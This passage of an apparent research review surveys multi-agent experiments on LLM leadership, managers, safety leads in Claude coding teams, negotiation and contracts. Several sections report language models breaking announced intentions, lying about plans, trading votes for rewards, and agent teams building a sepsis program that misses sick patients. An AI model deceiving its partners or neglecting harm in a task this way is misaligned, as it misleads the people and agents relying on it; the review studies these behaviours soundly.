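Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare (the total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. A simple average of the eight settings in their tables gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. They also tested permanent leaders of each type. The table shows the average total catch in tons. The instructions told all agents to be honest in the "honest" settings and allowed agents to hide or distort information in the "free to deceive" settings.

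| Setting | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 118 | 179 | 221 | 101 |
| GPT-4o, free to deceive | 118 | 168 | 197 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 153 | 178 | 173 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, free to deceive | 127 | 133 | 166 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 114 | 213 | 224 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, free to deceive | 129 | 206 | 211 | 100 |
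| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest | 100 | 161 | 173 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, free to deceive | 100 | 134 | 135 | 100 |

A catch of 100 tons usually means that the group emptied the lake in the first month. Groups with a permanent competitive leader nearly always did this, even though the leader had no more right to fish than anyone else. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader caught more than groups with elections in seven of the eight settings. Groups with elections did better on average than groups with permanent leaders only because some permanent leaders were selfish. The main benefit of elections was to keep bad candidates out of office.

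Elections did not stop those candidates from fishing. In honest GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a month, while the altruistic and prosocial candidates took 4.7 tons each. Across honest GPT-4o groups, the average equality score, where 1 means equal catches, was 0.79 with elections and 0.97 with a permanent prosocial leader. So an elected leader can preserve the lake partly for the benefit of agents who ignore the quota.

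The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of leadership, because groups with elections also contain four candidates with instructed attitudes, which leaderless groups lack. All four fish, including the three who lose. An altruistic candidate who catches very little helps the lake whether or not anyone follows its policy. Separating the effect of leadership from that of the personalities would require groups with the same eight agents but no leader. The groups with a permanent prosocial leader come closer to isolating leadership, since only one agent has special instructions, and they also did much better than leaderless groups.

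Leaders did not always make groups last longer. When GPT-4.1 agents were free to deceive, groups of eight lasted 3.3 months with an elected leader and 3.4 without one. Honest Gemini groups lasted almost the full six months with or without a leader. Those without one preserved the lake by fishing too little, and those with an elected leader caught nearly twice as much.

### Managers who can punish and reward

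Seyedin and colleagues tested a different kind of authority in their Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a public pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 6.4 from its own contribution, so it would be 13.6 tokens better off keeping them, whatever the others contribute.

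A manager can remove this temptation. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed, and it can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes 3 from the target or gives the target 3. Spending 5 tokens to punish a free-rider takes 15 from that agent, more than it gained by keeping its tokens. The manager spends its own tokens, but its share of the pool rises by 6.4 per round if the free-rider starts contributing 20 tokens.

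The study counts an agent as cooperating if it contributes anything at all. A single token has the same effect on the cooperation rate as all 20, so the average contribution is often more informative. The two measures can diverge, as they did when Seyedin and colleagues varied the messages that agents could send in groups without a manager. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the table averages the results for six models:

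| Messages allowed | Cooperation rate | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9 |
| Private only | 70% | 9.5 |
| Public only | 92% | 14.5 |
| Public and private | 92% | 14.7 |

Claude agents had a cooperation rate of 100% in all four conditions, but they contributed 10 tokens each without messages and 20 with public ones, which raised their earnings from 26 to 32 tokens per round. Public messages probably work better than private ones because they let the whole group settle on one level of contribution, while a private message can coordinate only two agents. Public messages raised Qwen's cooperation rate from 0 to 55.5%, but a third of its stated intentions did not match what it then contributed.

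Seyedin and colleagues report that adding a manager raised Grok's cooperation rate from 16% to 100%, and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But the groups with managers could also send public and private messages, while the groups they were compared with could send none. With both kinds of message and no manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from the messages.

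Groups that mixed five different models give a cleaner test, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixtures had cooperation rates of 99 to 100%. Without one, the mixture that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, while the other five fell to between 80.5% and 90%. A manager helped mainly in groups that contained an unreliable member, though a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached 99.5% without one.

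The managers may not have needed to use their powers. In another experiment, a manager from one model family led four workers from another, and cooperation rates ranged from 91% to 100% with no recorded punishments or rewards. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to produce this cooperation, or the messages may again have been responsible.

There is a further reason for caution. Two of the experiments included the same condition, with copies of one model, no manager and no messages, but their results differ widely:

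| Model | Cooperation rate, baseline experiment | Cooperation rate, message experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 97% |
| Grok | 16% | 4.5% |

Seyedin and colleagues describe the two conditions in the same terms in both the main text and the appendix, and do not explain the differences. They ran each condition only two to five times and report no measure of variation between runs. If a cooperation rate can move by 40 percentage points without a change in the rules, a smaller difference between two sets of rules is weak evidence that the rules caused it.

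### Salaries, secrecy and elections

Agents offered more private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote, when the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered such deals, making 20 and 12 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary, their offers rose to 24 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made some too. GPT-4o made none in either case. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

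Deal-making did not necessarily hurt the group. Claude made the most offers when the manager's job was unpaid, and groups of Claude agents also earned the most under elected managers. Some offers promised to reward agents who contributed, which is what a good manager should do. Others may have used the manager's budget to buy votes, and the study cannot always distinguish between the two.

Secrecy about punishment had a small effect on honesty. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a stated intention to contribute. When agents lost tokens without learning who had punished them, these models broke their stated intentions in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases, respectively. Qwen broke its stated intentions in about 21% of cases under both conditions.

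Elections rarely replaced the manager. Agents voted every five rounds, and the manager could stand again and vote for itself. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Claude and Grok. The manager's opponents usually split their votes among several candidates, so the manager won with less than a majority.

This may be why the method of choosing a manager mattered so little, since a group can control its leader through elections only if the voters can unite behind a challenger. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 302 tokens each under a permanent manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 when the job rotated every round.

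### Making one agent responsible for safety

In the games discussed so far, the interests of leaders and followers partly conflict. A team with a common goal can also fail if each member assumes a problem is someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of Claude agents.

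In each team, a project manager divided a programming task into eight parts, and eight coders completed one part each. In the main task, the team built a program to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The team could not do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

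A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

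These teams already had an agent in charge, a project manager that understood the whole task. But the coders kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried group chats, reviews of each other's work, telling every coder that it was responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap.

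Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. This agent had to make sure the whole program was safe, and it could change any file, including other coders' work. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with an ordinary team. The gain was largest, at 32 points, when the project manager also wrote a document of safety requirements for everyone.

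Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's benefit when teams used it without a lead. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts without making them check the whole program.

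This supports diffusion of responsibility as a cause but does not prove it, because the analysis rests on correlations between behaviour and results. The link was also weaker in the news task, where Opus 4.6 teams with both a lead and a document were still 8 points behind a single agent. Catching more sepsis cases also meant spending more money, so the remedies moved the teams closer to the choice a single agent would have made, without making them better at everything.

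### Why the results differ

The three games gave their leaders very different positions:

| | SovSim | AgentElect | Hierarchical Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader can do | Harvest last, and without a limit if it is a king | Propose a policy and report catches | Punish and reward |
| What the others can see | The true pool, unless the king controls the figure | The leader's report first, the true catches later | Total contributions and, in most versions, punishments |
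| Whether the group can replace the leader | No | Every month, unless the leader is permanent | Every five rounds in most versions, but it rarely does |
| Results without a leader | 95% of runs survive | 29% of runs survive | 80.5–99.5% cooperation in mixed groups |
| Results with a leader | 65% survive with a boss, 27% with a king | 70% survive with an elected leader | 99–100% cooperation in mixed groups |

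Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the groups did without a leader. SovSim's equal groups nearly always kept the pool going, so a leader could hardly improve their survival but could easily reduce it. Most leaderless groups in AgentElect emptied the lake, so a leader had much more room to help. Coordination was also harder in AgentElect, because the fish grew back at an unpredictable rate and eight or more agents had to settle on a quota. A leader's proposal gave them a number to agree on. SovSim's agents could not hold discussions, so a boss or king could not help in this way.

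The leader's powers also matter, and the best evidence is Borah's comparison of bosses and kings. Both move last and see what the others have taken, and they differ only in whether there is a limit on how much they can take. Removing the limit cut the number of surviving runs from 36 to 15 out of 55. But in *Aligning AI Teams*, extra power helped, because the safety lead could use it to repair other agents' work and had nothing to gain by misusing it. The effect of authority therefore depends on whether the leader can use it to enrich itself at the group's expense.

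The evidence on what others can see is weaker. In AgentElect, letting agents deceive lowered the average catch from 183 to 160 tons in groups with elected leaders, but only from 121 to 118 tons in groups without leaders. Honesty may matter more when a group relies on one agent's proposals and reports. But every agent in the groups with leaders was free to deceive, so the leaders' reports may not have caused the drop. In SovSim, a king's false reports mainly changed who got what, and in the Hierarchical Game, secret punishments led to only a few more broken promises.

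The group's ability to replace its leader has the least support as an explanation. In AgentElect, elections helped by selecting considerate leaders, but groups that could not replace such a leader usually did even better. In the Hierarchical Game, voters almost never removed anyone. The threat of removal might still restrain a leader who would otherwise exploit the group, but none of the three studies isolates that effect.

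The explanation also leaves out the leader's motives. Under identical rules, kings run by Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved the pool in all five runs, while kings run by Gemma-3-27B preserved it in none. In AgentElect, changing a permanent leader's instructions from prosocial to competitive cut the average catch from 188 tons to 101. Limits on a leader's power matter most when the group cannot predict how the leader will behave.

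An experiment combining these designs could test the role of elections directly. It would give an elected leader a king's right to the whole pool, keep the same agents in every group, and vary only whether the others could vote the leader out. It could also compare elections with a binding contract that limits the leader's harvest in advance. Groups that include people would need their own tests, since people may not respond to a machine in charge as these agents did.

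## How does modelling the other side change a negotiation?

Agents without a leader can try to settle a conflict of interest by making each other offers. A negotiation protocol determines who can propose what and when, and whether an agreement is binding. In the experiments below, an accepted offer takes effect immediately, so neither side has to trust the other to keep a promise.

Knowing what the other side wants can help a negotiator find trades that increase the gain for both. It can also help the negotiator find the least the other side will accept, which changes how they split that gain. In simulations, an agent with a little theory of mind often ends up helping its partner more than itself, and correcting this takes deeper reasoning. Language models often identify what their partner wants but gain little from doing so.

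### A trade that helps both sides

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues designed the board game Colored Trails to study decisions in groups of people and computer agents. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) used a two-player version with 25 tiles, each in one of five colours. Both players start in the centre with four chips of random colours, and each has a secret goal at least three steps away. To step onto a tile, a player hands in one chip of that tile's colour. A player scores 100 points for each step towards its goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip.

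In one of the paper's examples, agent A is three steps from its goal. It can pay for two of them and would have two grey chips left over, for a score of 300. It lacks a white chip, and agent B has three. Two different trades would let A reach its goal with no chips to spare, for a score of 800. If B's goal is the bottom-left corner, the trades compare as follows:

| A gives | A receives | A gains | B gains | Joint gain |
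|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grey | 1 white | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 2 grey, 1 black | 2 white | 500 | 200 | 700 |

The second trade is no worse for A than the first, and B is more likely to accept it. But A can only predict this by thinking about B's goal, which A does not know.

The players take turns making offers. Whoever receives an offer can accept it, reply with a counteroffer, or withdraw, in which case both keep their original chips. Both players lose 1 point each round.

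### What agents learn from a refusal

An order-0 agent, which models only behaviour, estimates the chance that its partner will accept an offer from how often partners have accepted offers of the same size. Suppose partners have accepted 88% of offers that gave them two chips for one. If A offers B two grey chips for one white, A will have 800 points if B accepts and 300 if B refuses, so the offer is worth 0.88 × 800 + 0.12 × 300 = 740 points on average. A could instead ask for two white chips for one grey, which would bring it 900 points if B accepted. That is the better offer only if A thinks the chance of B accepting it is at least 73%.

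If B refuses, A lowers its estimates for similar offers:

new chance = old chance × (1 − λ)^*m*

Here *m* is the number of colours in which the new offer would give A at least as many chips as the refused one did, and λ is the learning speed, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.2, A's estimate of the chance that the refused offer would be accepted falls to 33% of its previous value (0.8⁵). The estimate for an offer that asks for fewer chips of one colour falls only to 41% (0.8⁴), so A gradually becomes more willing to concede. Agents that learn slowly are more stubborn, and an agent with λ = 0 never revises its estimates and keeps repeating the same offer.

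An order-1 agent also uses the counteroffer to infer its partner's goal. Suppose B refuses and asks for A's black chip in exchange for a grey one. This trade would bring B 600 points if its goal were the bottom-right corner, but only 50 if it were the bottom-left. With a bottom-left goal, B could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead. A therefore considers the bottom-right corner more likely and rules out every goal for which the trade would not help B.

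An order-2 agent, A, expects its partner, B, to treat A's offers as evidence about A's goal. One possible offer would let B rule out five of the twelve places where that goal could be, while another would rule out only two. A can make the more revealing offer to help B propose something useful, or it can try to mislead B about the goal, depending on which it expects will earn it more. B's counteroffer then gives A evidence about both B's goal and how deeply B reasons.

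### Why stubbornness pays

De Weerd and colleagues simulated each pairing in 10 runs, each with 200 practice games followed by 1,000 games. Every game used a new board, and they repeated the simulations with different learning speeds.

| Orders of the pair | Who gains more | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The slower learner, unless both have λ = 0 | Over 400 points at best, but negotiation fails if both have λ = 0 |
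| 0 and 1 | Order 0 | No higher than for two order-0 agents |
| 1 and 1 | Usually the slower learner | Highest when both learn fast |
| 1 and 2 | Order 2 | Depends mainly on how fast the order-1 agent learns |
| 2 and 2 | Nearly equal | Highest when both learn slowly, which also suits each of them |

Two order-0 agents reached their best result with learning speeds of about 0.2, taking 4.4 turns on average. But either could gain more by learning more slowly and letting the other concede first. When neither learned at all, they repeated incompatible offers and only lost points.

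This is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the comparison De Weerd and colleagues make. An agent facing a completely stubborn partner does better by conceding than by being stubborn too. Natural selection would favour slower learning, as they argue, but some agents could still benefit from staying flexible.

An order-1 agent can prevent the breakdown by looking for an offer that its stubborn partner will accept. It gets the smaller share, which is still better than no deal. But an order-1 agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less withdrew without making an offer when it went first against an order-0 partner. It assumed that its partner learned as slowly as it did, so it expected to lose more by negotiating than it would gain.

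Order-2 agents usually earned more than order-1 partners, regardless of which agent opened or how fast each learned. Against order-0 partners, they did no better than order-1 agents did. Two order-2 agents split the gain almost evenly, and neither could earn more by becoming more stubborn than was good for the pair. They did this without placing any value on each other's payoff.

In simulations by De Weerd and colleagues, theory of mind made a reasonably good outcome more stable. The results did not support their expectation that it would raise joint gains directly. The best joint gain for two order-2 agents was lower than the best for two order-0 agents, partly because order-2 agents used rounds to make offers they expected their partner to refuse.

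### People at the table

To find out whether people reason this way, de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, had 27 students play Colored Trails against a computer. Each student played 24 games, eight against an order-0 agent, eight against an order-1 agent and eight against an order-2 agent. The students knew they would face different opponents, but not that these would differ in how deeply they reasoned. Delay carried no penalty, but each game allowed at most six offers.

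An order-3 agent then compared the students' offers with those that agents of each lower order would have made. In all three conditions, the offers looked more like order-1 or order-2 reasoning than order-0, and significantly more like order-2 reasoning when the partner was an order-2 agent. The students adjusted within a few games, whereas people in many earlier experiments needed many trials to adjust to a partner with theory of mind.

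The students' scores fit the simulations less well. According to de Weerd and colleagues, students scored 60 points more than order-0 agents, 50 points less than order-1 agents and about the same as order-2 agents. In the simulations, order-1 agents usually got the smaller share, so students who really reasoned at order 2 should have beaten them.

The different rules may explain this, or the students may have made offers that resembled order-2 reasoning without reasoning that way. The experimenters also chose games in which the three orders would lead to different outcomes, so people may use less theory of mind in ordinary negotiations. Still, deals with order-2 agents came closest to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing, and deals with order-1 agents were furthest from it.

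### Unfamiliar boards and rival proposers

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) changes the game so that two proposers compete to trade with one responder. Each proposer makes one offer, and the responder accepts the better one or refuses both. All goals are visible, so the hard part is predicting the rival's offer. Scores are also much lower, with 50 points for reaching the goal.

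In one example, an order-1 proposer expects its rival to make one of two offers with equal probability. One would cost the responder 10 points and the other would bring it 55. The proposer compares two offers of its own:

| Proposer gains | Responder gains | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain for proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 55 | 75% | 56.25 |
| 70 | 60 | 100% | 70 |

The more generous offer is better for the proposer because it is certain to beat the rival's.

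The proposers practised for 1,000 games before a final game that counted. When the board, chips and goals never changed, an order-0 proposer facing an order-0 rival gained 14.8 points in that final game, and an order-1 proposer facing the same rival gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the order-0 proposer gained nothing and the order-1 proposer gained 22.0. Orders 2 and 3 helped further against rivals with theory of mind, but order 4 added nothing.

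Part of this contrast comes from the design of the order-0 agent. In the earlier two-player study, it grouped offers by the number of chips that changed hands, so its experience carried over to new boards. In the 2022 study, it treated each new board as completely unfamiliar, so it asked for all the chips. A simple learner that could generalise across boards would probably have narrowed the gap.

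The responder, which had no theory of mind, benefited most from the proposers' reasoning. On the unchanging board, its gain rose from 21.4 points when both proposers were order 0 to 28.1 when both were order 2, while each proposer's gain fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4. The total for all three players rose from about 51 to 57, and the responder received all of the increase because the proposers competed with each other.

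### Language models in the ultimatum game

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of the Ultimatum Game. The proposer offered a split of $10 and could try again after a refusal, for up to five rounds. The prompts told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also told it either to answer directly or to reason in one of four ways: step by step, by reflecting on its own beliefs and desires, by considering its partner's, or by considering both. The experiment consisted of 2,700 games across six models.

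Two fair agents always reached a deal, and two greedy agents reached one in 93.7% of games. Greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 opening offers, but on average they settled for only 60 to 64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, based on experiments with people. They suspect that training models to be cooperative keeps them from fully playing a selfish role, but they did not test this.

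The study by Yadav and colleagues provides little evidence that theory of mind changed the bargaining. Proposers that considered their partner came closer to the expected human behaviour than those that reasoned step by step, by 0.16 on the paper's deviation score, but proposers that answered directly came closer by almost as much, 0.14. When the researchers repeated the analysis allowing for similarities between related games, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, while the effects of the assigned motives largely remained. The score measures how closely agents match human norms, so a better score does not mean that an agent earned more or that the pair bargained well.

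### Knowing what the partner wants, and using it

Two experiments from 2026 measured what agents gained from negotiating. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues) had language models negotiate five issues in a job offer or supply contract. On one issue, both sides secretly wanted the same thing. There were only 3,125 possible deals, so the researchers could calculate the value of each.

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but lost an average of 20.5% of the joint value available. Picking at random from the deals both sides would accept would have lost 24.1%. The agents also missed the best outcome on the shared-interest issue in 76.6% of deals, about as often as random choice would.

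The models were weak at inferring each other's priorities. When asked for their partner's top priority, they were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also tended to attribute their own priorities to others. When a model was given a finished negotiation to read, it identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time if its own payoffs matched that negotiator's, but only 51.6% if they were reversed. A test in which both sides have similar priorities would therefore make models look better at theory of mind than they are.

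Better information does not solve the problem by itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, and gave some of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Informed agents described these priorities accurately in their reasoning. The table shows average payoffs, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal:

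| Who was informed | Buyer | Seller | Joint payoff | No deal | Joint payoff, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The last column includes failed negotiations, assuming the published averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment. Under that assumption, informing only the seller also lowered the joint payoff. But with 100 negotiations per condition, the rise in failures could be due to chance.

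Sellers used what they knew to please the buyer without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the warranty or interior, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. Cosentino and colleagues then required every offer to include both a concession and a request. Among informed pairs, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

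Training models to reason about the other side may work better than instructing them to. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model could often tell what its partner wanted but was much worse at predicting what the partner would do. Training it on examples of theory-of-mind reasoning also made it a stronger negotiator, even though the training did not reward good deals. Cosentino's sellers may also need to predict their partner's response better, since a seller has to know which demands a buyer would meet in return for a concession.

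### How the offer rules change the value of a model

When agents can exchange many offers, even an order-0 agent can learn what its partner will accept before the negotiation ends. With a single offer, it has to be right the first time. De Weerd and colleagues say this partly explains why theory of mind helped more consistently in their one-offer game. But repeated offers make order 2 more useful, because an agent can use an early offer to send a message. The two games also differ in the number of players and in whether goals are visible, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of allowing more offers.

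The opening offer also matters. Order-0 and order-1 agents open with something they expect their partner to accept, while order-2 agents often open with an offer meant to change their partner's beliefs, which tends to be less generous. In the games with students, both sides generally earned about 15 points more when the computer opened, but students facing an order-2 agent did better when they opened themselves. In the car negotiations, the first price proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. An opening offer can therefore matter more than an accurate model of the partner if the agents simply adjust from the first number they see.

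The Colored Trails simulations deducted only 1 point per round of negotiation. An agent that holds out for one more spare chip, worth 50 points, therefore comes out ahead if its partner gives in within 49 extra rounds. With a 20-point deduction, the partner would have to give in within two. A larger deduction should therefore discourage stubbornness, but order-2 agents would also lose more points when they send messages through offers they expect to fail.

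Yadav and colleagues ran ultimatum games with no penalty for delay. They treat accepting the first offer as economically rational, which makes sense when there is only one round. With five rounds, a responder can refuse four times to see whether the offers improve and still accept the fifth.

A deadline gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. In the student games, the player who received the sixth offer could only accept it or withdraw. The player making that offer could ask for nearly everything, but only if it had already worked out its partner's goal and so knew how little the partner would accept. None of these experiments varied the deadline or the penalty for delay while keeping the agents the same, so they did not test how much either rule changes the value of theory of mind.

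## What do binding agreements add to talk?

In the negotiations above, an accepted offer took effect at once. Many agreements instead concern what the parties will do later, so each side must decide whether to keep its word. Economists call messages cheap talk if they have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A contract, by contrast, changes what the parties earn if they break it.

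### What a promise can do on its own

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

| Game | Promise | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No | No |
| Stag Hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
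| Battle of the Sexes | "I am going to the opera" | Yes | Yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, and it wants its partner to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. Whether talk helps is less clear in the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if not, so even a player who plans to defect would like its partner to believe it will cooperate. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that a promise to cooperate is therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the players a good deal.

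In Battle of the Sexes the promise passes both tests, but the players may make conflicting promises. Suppose both name a place at the same moment, go there if they agree, and otherwise choose at random as before. In the symmetric equilibrium, each names their own favourite four times in five. They then meet 62% of the time, compared with 44% without talk, and average 0.93 points instead of 0.67. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) likewise finds that talk achieves partial coordination in such games, but never complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

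People often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma after talking. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many of them prefer to cooperate if the other player does, which turns the game into a coordination game.

However, language models do not reliably keep promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-round game. Each model was given an announcement of what it would do, saw the other players' announcements, and then acted in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Some of these departures helped the model without hurting the group, and in most cases the model's reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The models had not written the announcements, so they may not have treated them as promises.

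In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models each formed a private plan, made an announcement and then acted, over ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never honest in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

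### The smallest payment that works

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 3 to the cooperator. The payoffs become:

| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

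Cooperating now yields 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperating is always the best choice.

Let *t* be the payment. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − *t*, so cooperating is better if *t* is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields *t* and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better if *t* is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperating better in both cases, and the smallest such whole number is 3. At exactly 2, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent. A payment between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken, because defecting is still better against a cooperator but cooperating is now better against a defector.

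Both players have a reason to sign, since each expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything. The contract also removes the need for theory of mind during play, because neither player has to predict the other's move.

### Contracts for learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) added such contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments between agents based on the situation and everyone's actions. It can also include a payment on signing. If all agents accept, they play the game with the payments added to their rewards. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. Agents can still take any action under a contract, and the payments follow automatically.

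Their theorem covers games played over many steps. It says that total reward is as high as possible in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing its own at any point in the game. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All agents can see the full state of the game, and the contract can depend on everyone's actions.
- The available contracts include payments large enough to cancel anything an agent could earn in the whole game. If no step brings more than 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, that means payments of up to 100 points.
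- Only one agent makes proposals, and the others accept any contract that leaves them better off.

The proof works because the proposer can claim the entire gain. In the example above, the best total is 6, and the partner gets 1 without a contract. The proposer can demand a signing payment of 2, which leaves the partner with 3 − 2 = 1 and gives the proposer 3 + 2 = 5. The proposer keeps everything above the partner's 1 point, so it does best by maximizing the total, which guarantees the group's gain but also an unfair split.

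Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails, because an agent may use one contract to improve its position in negotiating the next, even if doing so lowers total reward. They suggest limiting the size of payments to make outcomes fairer, though this may reduce total reward.

In their experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents learned five games. In Clean Up, a contract gave an agent up to 0.2 points from the others for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could give them some of its reward in exchange for letting it through. Contracts produced the best possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every group size. Agents that learned separately did much worse. So did agents that could only reward each other voluntarily, because an agent has no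 reason to give a reward once the other has acted.

Standard training worked less well in Clean Up with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions, except in a two-agent harvesting game with little conflict.

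These results measure the agents' total reward, not how they shared it. The researchers also wrote the contracts and worked out which behaviour to pay for, which is often the hardest part of writing a contract. The agents chose only a single number, such as the price per piece of waste.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

When no outside authority enforces contracts, the players themselves may be able to. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players talk before each turn and then move simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

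The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them one of two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, two agents agree to peace for the next turn if each offers it to the other. Under Propose-Choose, each agent can offer every other agent a pair of exact moves, one for each side. Each agent then chooses one of the offers it has made or received, and an offer becomes a deal if both sides choose it. The agents judged offers by simulating the next turn and favoured deals that balanced the two sides' gains.

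When agreements were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that broke agreements. The more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the most profitable response. It won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

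They tried two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with it. The other, the sanctioning agent, also tried to make the offender lose. For the rest of the game it chose moves to maximise:

own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning

Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the offenders' advantage. Sanctions worked even better, and when sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than offenders.

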